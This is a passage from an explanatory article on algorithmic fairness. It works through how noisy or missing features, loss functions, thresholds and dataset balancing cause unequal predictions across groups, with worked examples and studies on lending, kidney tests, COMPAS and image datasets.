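The university could add group membership as a feature. The model can then fit a separate line for each group. Only the variance within a group now counts toward the slope, which becomes 100 / 150, or two thirds. The predictions are 60 + ⅔ × (test score − 60) for A and 40 + ⅔ × (test score − 40) for B. Each group's average error falls to zero, and the average squared error falls from 40 to about 33.

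But if two students, one from each group, both have a true score of 50, the model now predicts, on average, 53.3 for the student from A and 46.7 for the student from B. Their predicted scores differ by 6.7 points because of their groups, even though they know the subject equally well.

The same two numbers are also accurate predictions for students whose *test* score is 50, because their true scores average 53.3 in group A and 46.7 in group B. A test score of 50 is low for group A, so bad luck probably played a part, and high for group B, so good luck probably did. Using the group as a feature makes the model fairer to people with the same test score, in the sense that its predictions mean the same thing for both groups, but less fair to people with the same true score. While the noise remains, no choice about the group feature is fair in both comparisons.

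### A missing feature is unlimited noise

As the noise grows, the test becomes less informative about the student, and the slope moves toward zero. With infinite noise, the model makes no use of the test, as if nobody had recorded it. Khani and Liang therefore treat an omitted feature as the limiting case of a noisy one. The table shows this calculation for the two equal groups.

| Noise variance | Slope, group hidden | Error in each group's average, group hidden | Difference between two students with a true score of 50, group known |
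|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 5 | 13.3 |
| Infinite (no test) | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Without the test, a model that isn't given the group predicts 50 for everyone. A model that is given the group predicts 60 for everyone in A and 40 for everyone in B, so its predictions depend on group alone. Most models have other features that partly make up for a missing one, which reduces the effect. Still, framing can produce unequal errors even when it deletes the same item from every record.

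### Should a model know who belongs to which group?

This arithmetic can support both sides of a long dispute over whether predictive models should use race and sex. People who want models to use group membership point to cases where hiding it makes predictions wrong for a whole group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose model does not use race or sex. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, and loans to women earned 9.1%.

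The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. It underestimated the risk that Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but barely improved the ranking of borrowers overall. The errors are consistent with attenuation, because Black borrowers defaulted more than average, women defaulted less than men, and a model with incomplete information estimates each group's risk as too close to the average. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest that the permitted features may miss things such as help from family in a crisis. They also had to infer race and sex from names and other data, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

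US fair lending law forbids the correction, which would also have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. In medicine the same correction often helps Black patients, because a patient whose risk is underestimated may miss care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a diabetes model without race underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients, which can lead to mistakes about whom to screen.

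Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a similar pattern in colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants. The records were probably noisier for Black participants, who were more likely not to know their family history. When the researchers let the model use race, Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The researchers warn that adjusting for race can fail if the label is biased, as it was when hospitals predicted cost instead of illness.

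The case for hiding the group is based on fairness to individuals. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes a hypothetical case of two defendants with the same age, sex and criminal history. A court's risk tool rates one, who is Black, as high risk and the other, who is White, as low risk. The paper argues that any check on whether the tool treats similar people alike may consider age and sex but should ignore race, because a correlation between race and violence is a product of past discrimination.

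A supporter of using race could answer that defendants with identical records may still differ in ways the records omit, just as students with the same test score may have different true scores. That is a good argument about averages, but no amount of data could settle whether a court may hold the average against a particular defendant.

Models that use group membership also adapt more slowly when the groups change. Suppose better schools raise group B's average to 60, the same as A's. A model trained before the change without group membership immediately gives both groups the same average prediction, 58. One trained before the change with group membership predicts 60 for A and 53.3 for B, although the groups are now identical. Khani and Liang show that retraining removes this gap only gradually. When nine tenths of the training data come from after the change, roughly a tenth of the gap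 remains.

Hiding the group from the model may not work. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that features such as location can reveal group membership indirectly. A model with such features behaves somewhere between the two versions in the example. Comparing people with equal true scores is also impractical, because an organization that knew those scores would not need the model. Some statisticians also object to asking how a model would treat the same person with a different race or sex, because nobody can change those characteristics while keeping the rest of the person's life the same.

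### A way out: measure better

Doctors have had this same debate about kidney tests. Directly measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is costly, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An older equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

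*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the alternatives with direct measurements from 4,050 people. The table gives median errors in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
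| Same equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting the equation split the error between the groups but left the gap as wide as before. The researchers varied the share of Black participants in the data used to build the refitted equation from 0 to 100%, which changed each group's error but not the gap. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same kidney function. This systematic difference between the groups differs slightly from the equal noise in the university example, but it creates the same dilemma about whether to use race.

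Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrowed the gap without using race and made the estimates more accurate for both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies. Equations based on cystatin C alone had average errors of about 0.5 for Black participants and 0.1 for others, while creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low for Black participants. Cystatin C alone is less reliable for individual patients than the two markers together, so the combination looks like the better choice.

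Better measurement helps because it reduces the noise that causes the conflict. If the university gave every student two tests and averaged them, the noise variance would fall from 50 to 25. The error in each group's average would drop from 2 points to 1.1 with the group hidden, and the difference between equally able students would drop from 6.7 to 4 with the group known. Khani and Liang recommend repeated measurements for this reason.

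### Adding noise to real data

To see whether the theory holds outside its assumptions, Khani and Liang used three real datasets, one of which they divided both by race and by sex. They added equal random noise to every feature except group membership, and in separate runs removed features one at a time. They trained least-squares models with and without group membership and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the results of adding noise. It gives differences between the groups' averages in standard deviations of the label, and differences between their variances as a fraction of the label's total variance.

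| Cases and label | Groups | Difference in average | Difference in variance | Gap in average error, group hidden | Gap in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 US communities, violent crime | Whiter half and the rest | 1.10 | 0.96 | Grew | Grew |
| 20,798 law students, final grades | White and non-white | 0.87 | 0.01 | Grew | Grew only with group hidden |
| 649 Portuguese school students, final grades | Male and female | 0.26 | 0.12 | Grew | No increase |
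| The same law students | Male and female | 0.005 | 0.04 | No increase | No increase |

The effect of group size is clearest among the law students. White students made up 86% of them, and the groups' variances were almost equal. The theory therefore predicts larger squared errors for the minority when the model isn't given group membership, and no such gap when it is. Both predictions held. As the noise increased, models that could use group membership also gave it more weight, except where the groups had similar averages.

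These datasets broke several of the theorem's assumptions, because the original features were already imperfect and the true relationships were probably not straight lines. That makes the agreement more impressive. But the researchers added the noise themselves, so the experiment can't show how much of an ordinary model's unfairness comes from equal noise.

### Faces squeezed into a few bits

Image compression also discards detail from everyone. A neural compression program has an encoder, which turns a picture into a short string of bits, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. Training minimizes

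distortion + λ × number of bits,

where distortion is usually the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and λ sets how much the developer cares about saving space. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine such models on faces. At the lowest setting they showed to human judges, about 0.02 bits per pixel, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels has to fit into roughly 82 bits.

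The researchers trained the models on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which more than 70% of the people are White. They then compressed and rebuilt other faces labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian, and used image classifiers to check whether features such as skin type, eye type and hair type had survived. At low bitrates, the classifiers became much worse at recognizing the skin type of African faces, whose skin tended to come out lighter, while their accuracy for the other groups stayed fairly stable. All nine models had this problem. Accuracy on eye type fell most for Asian faces.

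Two standard measures of distortion showed almost no difference between the groups, and a third showed a slight one. These measures score the whole picture, so a face that has lost its skin tone can score about the same as one that has lost some fine detail elsewhere. A developer who relied on them would conclude that compression affected all groups equally.

Attenuation could explain why skin tone would change in one direction. A decoder with too few bits has to fill in missing detail, and the results that minimize average error are close to typical training faces. Qiu's team did not test this explanation, and different models lost different details. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, did worst on skin type but best on eye type.

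Training on racially balanced data had mixed results. FaceARG, which has similar numbers of faces from four racial groups, reduced the skin-type gap for some models at moderate bitrates, but the gap still grew as the bitrate fell. FairFace, which balances seven groups, did not reduce the gap and sometimes widened it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because FairFace's photographs show more varied poses, and because a dataset can balance races without balancing skin types within each race.

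The researchers then trained models on African faces alone, which clearly helped only one of them. In the labelled test collection, 58% of African faces had the second-darkest of six skin types and 39% had the darkest, so a model trained on a similar mix could still drift toward the more common, lighter type. When they trained one model only on faces with the darkest type, it preserved that skin color much better.

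Even then, the classifier assigned 30% of the darkest faces to a skin type three steps lighter. Part of the measured gap came from the classifier. Blurring the original photographs made it misclassify more than 30% of African faces, compared with at most 6% in other groups. People were less easily misled, but their accuracy in identifying the original skin type of African faces still fell by 32% after compression. The human judges saw only African faces, so their answers confirm that the compressed faces looked lighter but don't measure how much smaller the loss was for other groups.

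## Can predictions be unfair when the labels are fair?

In the university example, noisy features narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions from 20 points to 16. A model can also widen a gap, or create one, when every label is correct. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness. They measure it by comparing two gaps:

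introduced unfairness = size of the gap in average predictions − size of the gap in average labels.

For the university, this is 16 − 20 = −4, so the model reduced the gap. A model that predicts every label correctly always scores zero because its predictions match the labels, so only an imperfect model can introduce unfairness.

### How a yes-or-no answer magnifies a small gap

Suppose a company wants to predict which job applicants will pass a hiring test, and knows only whether each applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% studied statistics. Among the women, the proportions are reversed. Maths graduates of either sex pass 51% of the time, and statistics graduates 49%. The pass rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

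A model that outputs probabilities gives mathematicians 0.51 and statisticians 0.49, which reproduces the gap of 0.012 exactly. A model that must answer "pass" or "fail" with as few mistakes as possible passes every mathematician and fails every statistician. It therefore passes 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, so its introduced unfairness is 0.588.

The pass-or-fail model gives the company very little extra accuracy. If equal numbers of men and women apply, it is right 51% of the time, while passing everyone would be right 50% of the time and leave no gap between men and women.

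The two models differ because of the loss. Suppose a share p of the people with certain features pass. If the model predicts q for them, its average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. Cross-entropy, another common loss, also has its minimum there. A loss that simply counts mistakes (zero-one loss) is lowest when the model answers "pass" for any p above one half and "fail" for any p below it, however close p is to one half.

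Training with squared error doesn't change the decisions if the company then applies a threshold of 0.5 to the scores. In an extreme case from *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024), a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men, and its model's only input is the applicant's sex. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires every man and no women. The threshold accounts for 98 points of the 100-point gap, and the original data for the other two.

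Thresholds can also shrink a gap. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all. The result depends on how many people in each group are near the threshold, which average scores don't show.

One remedy is to accept each person at random, with a probability equal to their score. Ashurst and colleagues point out that this keeps the decisions as fair, on average, as the scores. But in the hiring example, these decisions are right only 50.02% of the time, and two applicants with the same degree can get different answers. Some tasks, such as deciding how much to pay an insurance customer, avoid the problem because they don't need a yes-or-no answer.

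### A gap that the labels don't have

In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a music school wants to predict who will pass its final exam, using only the result of an entry test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. In both groups, 95% of people with high aptitude pass the final exam, and 5% of people with low aptitude do. Exactly half of each group therefore passes, so there is no gap in the labels.

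The entry test is biased. It passes every man with high aptitude but only 90% of the women with high aptitude, along with 5% of everyone with low aptitude. As a result, 52.5% of men pass it and 47.5% of women. The table shows the best predictions under three arrangements. (The figures follow from the rates above, and correct two misprints in the published table.)

| Model | Men who passed the entry test | Men who failed it | Women who passed it | Women who failed it | Gap in average prediction |
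|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Probability, sex hidden | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.04 |
| Probability, sex known | 0.907 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 0.136 | 0 |

All the men who failed the entry test have low aptitude, but about one in ten of the women who failed have high aptitude. A model that isn't given a person's sex can't account for this difference. Among people who would pass the final exam, the pass-or-fail model rejects 14% of the women and 5% of the men, a larger difference than the gap of 0.05.

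Adding sex as a feature removes the gap in average predictions. It raises the scores of women who failed the entry test but slightly lowers the scores of those who passed, from 0.905 to 0.903. Ashurst and colleagues note that talented women who passed might find this unfair.

The improvement also disappears if the school applies a threshold of 0.5. All four scores stay on the same side of the threshold as before, so the gap is 0.05 again. Accepting people at random according to their scores would keep the gap at zero but reduce the share of correct decisions from 90.5% to 83%.

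### When can a model introduce unfairness?

Ashurst and colleagues represent each situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and ask when the best possible model would introduce unfairness. Their main theorem is that this can happen only if some feature is both useful for predicting the label and statistically linked to the group. If no useful feature has such a link, the best model can ignore the other features and give both groups the same average prediction, so the gap between its average predictions can't be larger than the gap in the labels.

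The converse of the theorem also holds. Whenever a diagram allows a useful feature to be linked to the group, there are some probabilities, though not necessarily all, for which every optimal model introduces unfairness. Almost any useful feature about people has some link to sex, race or age, so this condition is nearly always met.

For squared error and cross-entropy, two further conditions must hold. The model must not have the group as a feature, and the group must still help predict the label once the model has the other features. The hiring example fails the second condition, because a person's sex doesn't help predict the result once we know their degree. The music example meets both, because sex affects how to interpret the entry test.

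It follows that adding the group as a feature prevents introduced unfairness under these losses. The best prediction for each person is then the average label among people with the same features in the same group. Averaging those predictions over the whole group gives the group's average label:

E(Ŷ | A = a) = E(Y | A = a),

where Y is the label, Ŷ the prediction and A the group. The gap in the predictions must equal the gap in the labels, however poor the other features are. This is a strong argument for showing the model the group when the labels are fair. When they are not, the same equation guarantees that the model reproduces their unfairness, and the objections about treating equally able individuals differently still apply.

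These results apply to models with unlimited data and enough flexibility to find the best predictions. Real models can introduce unfairness for other reasons, such as being trained on too few examples of a group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes this problem in the automated scoring of students who are learning English.

To see how often the effect arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated random diagrams with six variables and random probabilities. They took 1,000 that met the conditions for zero-one loss and 1,000 that met the stricter conditions for losses such as squared error. Introduced unfairness exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set and 16% of the second, so the effect doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. But random diagrams are not a sample of real applications, and a gap of 0.01 may be too small to matter.

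### A smaller gap can hide an unfair penalty

Introduced unfairness compares overall averages, so it can miss a problem with a particular feature. Suppose reviewers rate job applicants and give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree. They also reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job. The men have more of it, so experience adds an average of 1 point to men's ratings and subtracts an average of 1 from women's. The model's only input is the degree, and 80% of the mathematicians are men while 80% of the statisticians are women.

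The model predicts the average rating for each degree, which is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. The overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the ratings to 0.72 in the predictions. Yet the model gives a statistician 1.2 points less than a mathematician with the same coding experience, although the reviewers valued the two degrees equally.

Ashurst and colleagues therefore also measure the effect of the group through each feature separately. The effect through the degree is zero in the ratings and 0.72 in the predictions. An auditor who thinks it reasonable to judge applicants by their degrees might otherwise miss that the degree has become a proxy for sex. Separating these effects requires knowing what causes what, which is often much harder to establish than a difference in averages.

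### Correct data don't settle which fairness measure to meet

A model that introduces no unfairness can still fail the usual fairness measures. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. At almost every threshold for classifying someone as high risk, the racial gap in its predictions was close to the gap in the recorded outcomes. But at all realistic thresholds there was a large racial gap in false positives, meaning people classified as high risk who did not reoffend.

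That gap was the subject of a public dispute in which both sides had their numbers right. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

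Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by simple arithmetic. Suppose a group has n people and a base rate of p, so np of them will reoffend. If the model misses a share FNR (the false-negative rate), it correctly flags np(1 − FNR) people. Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every person correctly flagged, the model must therefore wrongly flag (1 − PPV) / PPV others. Dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the n(1 − p) who won't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

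FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
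| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Nothing in the table depends on an error in the data. People in group A who won't reoffend are flagged at three times the rate of people in group B who won't reoffend, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula implies that the false-positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

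Chouldechova says a developer can give up equal miss rates, equal false-positive rates or equal precision. If COMPAS gave up equal miss rates, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend to match the White false-positive rate at the same precision. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to give up equal precision, for example by using a different threshold for each group. "High risk" would then mean a different probability of reoffending for each group.

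The Broward County labels are imperfect because they record new arrests instead of new crimes. In the national figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the true base rates and error rates could be quite different from the recorded ones. But better records would remove the conflict only if they showed equal base rates.

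### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's formula concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

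All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The hypothetical lender, whose groups repay at rates of 60% and 40%, shows why. Let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average score of people who default, both the same in each group. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 for group A, and
0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4 for group B.

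The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

The theorem doesn't depend on algorithms or training, so it also applies to a bank manager who estimates each applicant's chances. Equal base rates make it possible for a model to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. In the music example, half of each group passes the final exam, yet the pass-or-fail model wrongly rejects three times as large a share of the women as of the men. Giving everyone the same score would meet all three conditions, but it would be useless for choosing between people.

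Changing the base rates in a dataset does not change them in the world. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. Traditional measures then seemed to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends addressing the social causes of unequal base rates instead, a sound aim, but one a developer cannot achieve by editing a dataset.

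Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of the three basic measures: equal predictions, equal error rates and equal meaning. They also calculate the price of compromise. For a yes-or-no decision, add the gap in the share of each group selected to the larger of the gaps in true- and false-positive rates. The total must be at least

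difference in base rates × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 25%, a model that flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of others in one group must have gaps totalling at least 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A less informative model can have smaller gaps, and a model that ignores the features can have none.

Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of fairness tests can certify a model as fair. If the groups' data differ at all, some further test will detect a difference, even when base rates are equal. This is a useful warning against treating a checklist as proof, but every statistical difference counts as a violation in the theorem, and many differences between groups don't wrong anyone.

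### Is the conflict mild in practice?

The theorems concern exact equality, which developers rarely need. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. When they allowed small gaps, they found many models with nearly equal precision, miss rates and false-positive rates at once, both in their calculations and on five real datasets. Such models were often easier to find when places were scarce, as when a school can tutor only a few students.

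Chouldechova's formula helps explain these findings. If two groups have base rates of 40% and 30%, and the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both, the false-positive rates are 13.3% and 8.6%, a gap of less than 5 points. If places are so scarce that the model misses 90% of the people who need one, the false-positive rates at the same precision fall to 1.7% and 1.1%, and the gap to 0.6 points.

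In both cases, however, the false-positive rate is about 1.6 times as high in one group as in the other. Scarcity shrinks the gap in percentage points because the model selects very few people. How mild the conflict looks depends partly on whether one subtracts the rates or divides them, and ProPublica's best-known finding was a ratio.

Tolerance also helps less when base rates are far apart. With base rates of 50% and 25%, if precision and the miss rate may each differ by 5 points around the values in the earlier table, the gap in false positive rates is still at least about 8 points. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which used records from Broward County, concluded that the trade-offs in pretrial release decisions can be large in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is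 close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Bell and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a 10-point difference in base rates is often close enough for the tolerances they allow.

### Is one of the measures a mistake?

Another reply is that the conflict doesn't matter because some of the measures have little to do with fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends this view with an example about coins. In one version, 80 of the 100 people in room A hold coins that land heads 80% of the time, and the other 20 hold coins that land heads 20% of the time. In room B, 20 people hold the first kind of coin and 80 hold the second. A model that reads the true chance from each coin predicts heads for the 80% coins and tails for the others.

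The model treats every coin correctly, regardless of its room. But among coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 50% in room A and 6% in room B. If this model is fair, then fairness doesn't require equal false-positive rates. The model's scores are calibrated in both rooms, so the example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement for fairness.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply by Eleonora Viganò and colleagues, who argue that different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The model in Hedden's example uses each coin's own chance of landing heads. A court's risk tool instead estimates a defendant's risk from what similar people did, and may group together people whose real chances are quite different. This objection weakens the analogy but doesn't show that false-positive rates must be equal, because the arithmetic would produce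 unequal rates even if the tool used every defendant's true risk.

Calibration has critics as well. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias in itself, so it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The researcher Sharad Goel, whose argument appears in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, thinks that calibration is generally desirable but guarantees little, and that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Goel would often prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. This approach is attractive when the labels are good and the decision is about risk, but it puts no limit on the gap in false positives between groups.

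The choice also depends on the harm a mistake causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a medical screening test that leads to a second look, because the main harm is overlooking a sick person. For detention, it suggests equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor reads, it suggests calibration, because the doctor needs a given score to mean the same thing for every patient.

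Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects that all of these measures describe the algorithm, and that its statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. Two courts could use the same risk score, one to decide whom to jail and the other to decide who gets help with transport to a hearing. The false-positive rates would be identical, but the first court would jail the people it wrongly flagged, while the second would give them a bus ticket they didn't need.

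## Does balancing the dataset remove the bias?

When a model treats groups unequally, developers often try balancing its training data first, which is easy because it requires no change to the model. Yann LeCun recommended this for PULSE. But balancing doesn't always work. For instance, training on balanced face datasets did not reliably preserve skin tone in compressed photographs.

To remove the association between group and label, a developer can discard cases from the larger categories, copy cases from the smaller ones, or give every case the weight

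P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group).

Each person's weight is how common their combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the faithful sample of the hypothetical lender's applicants, 56% of people repaid and 20% belong to group B, but only 8% are members of B who repaid. Each member of B who repaid therefore gets a weight of 0.56 × 0.20 / 0.08 = 1.4, and each defaulter in B gets 0.44 × 0.20 / 0.12, or about 0.73. After weighting, 56% of each group appears to have repaid.

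The true rates are still 60% and 40%, so a lender that trains a model on the weighted cases will underestimate the risk in group B. Balancing makes more sense when the association should play no part in the answer. If most of the cooks in a photo collection are women, for example, a model should still recognize cooking when a man does it.

### Balanced photographs of men and women

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested balancing on photographs of people. Its models listed the objects in pictures from the COCO dataset and named the activity in pictures from the imSitu dataset. The models did not have to predict anyone's gender.

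To measure bias, the researchers trained separate models, called attackers, to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman without seeing the picture. One attacker received only the picture's true labels. In COCO, for instance, plates appear more often with women, so the label "plate" is a clue. Another attacker received only the original model's outputs. Leakage is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing gives 50%.

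Random errors reduce leakage, so comparing an imperfect model's outputs with perfect labels would be misleading. The researchers therefore changed true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model. They defined bias amplification as the leakage from the model's outputs minus the leakage from these altered labels.

They then discarded photographs until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. The table shows the results, with differences calculated before rounding.

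| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Leakage from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Leakage from the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
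| Model's F1 score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

After balancing, the labels barely predicted gender, but the models' outputs still predicted it. Amplification rose slightly. Balancing did reduce the outputs' leakage, from 20.5 points above chance to 13.2 on COCO, but only from 26.9 to 24.8 on imSitu.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking more often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so nobody could balance everything else in the pictures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

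Balancing also made the datasets much smaller. It removed almost three quarters of COCO's photographs, and the model became less accurate. The researchers didn't train a model on an equally small unbalanced sample, which would have separated the effect of balancing from the effect of size. Two partly balanced versions of COCO, with about 17,500 and 15,500 photographs, gave amplification of 10.3 and 9.7 points, so size doesn't seem to explain the result.

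Another weakness of the comparison is that the attacker on the model received a detailed score for each label, while the attacker on the dataset received only a "yes" or "no" for whether the label was present. A score of 0.97 carries more information than a "yes", so some of the amplification may come from this difference. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) add that results of this kind depend on the choice of attacker and don't show whether a model links women with cooking or cooking with women.

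Simpler measures work less well on balanced data. Many count how often a label and a group occur together. If women appear in 67% of the training pictures labelled "cooking" and in 90% of the pictures a model labels "cooking", the amplification is 23 points. But Tokas and colleagues point out that two common versions are based on the assumption that balanced labels leave no bias to amplify, so their score is zero even if the model has learned an association through hairnets or something else nobody labelled. A developer who balances a dataset and then uses one of these measures will therefore think the bias is gone.

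Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the training. They added a network to predict gender from the model's internal representation of a picture, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. With the original, unbalanced data, this cut amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered the F1 scores by only about 0.01 and 0.02. Combining this method with balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but made the models much less accurate.

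### Clues in the whole picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the clues such models could be using. They trained models to predict gender from COCO photographs with different parts removed. The table gives the models' AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
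| The photograph with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 0.75 |
| The positions of the person's joints and facial features | 0.65 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 0.58 |

Even the average color was a clue, probably because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields and many pictures of women are close-ups. The researchers found similar clues in a second dataset, OpenImages, and got similar results after balancing the numbers of men and women.

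Meister and colleagues stress that a clue to gender doesn't have to cause harm. For example, a model that recognizes skateboards doesn't need to use the color of the grass. But removing every clue would also remove much of the picture. When Meister and colleagues applied Wang and colleagues' method to the pixels themselves, 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background, where they might help identify an object.

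Balancing each clue separately would not be enough either. Imagine that aprons appear in half the pictures of women and half the pictures of men, and that stoves do too. Pictures of women always contain both objects or neither, while pictures of men always contain exactly one. A model could not infer gender from either object alone, but it could always do so by checking for both.

To rule this out, a developer would have to balance every combination of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Even if every training photograph in COCO had a different combination, they would cover only about 2% of them, and reweighting can't supply the missing ones.

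The same shortage appears with far fewer attributes. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, note that dividing medical images by several demographic attributes at once leaves too little training data in each subgroup. They instead group images by appearance and train the model to perform evenly across those groups.

### When the features work better for one group

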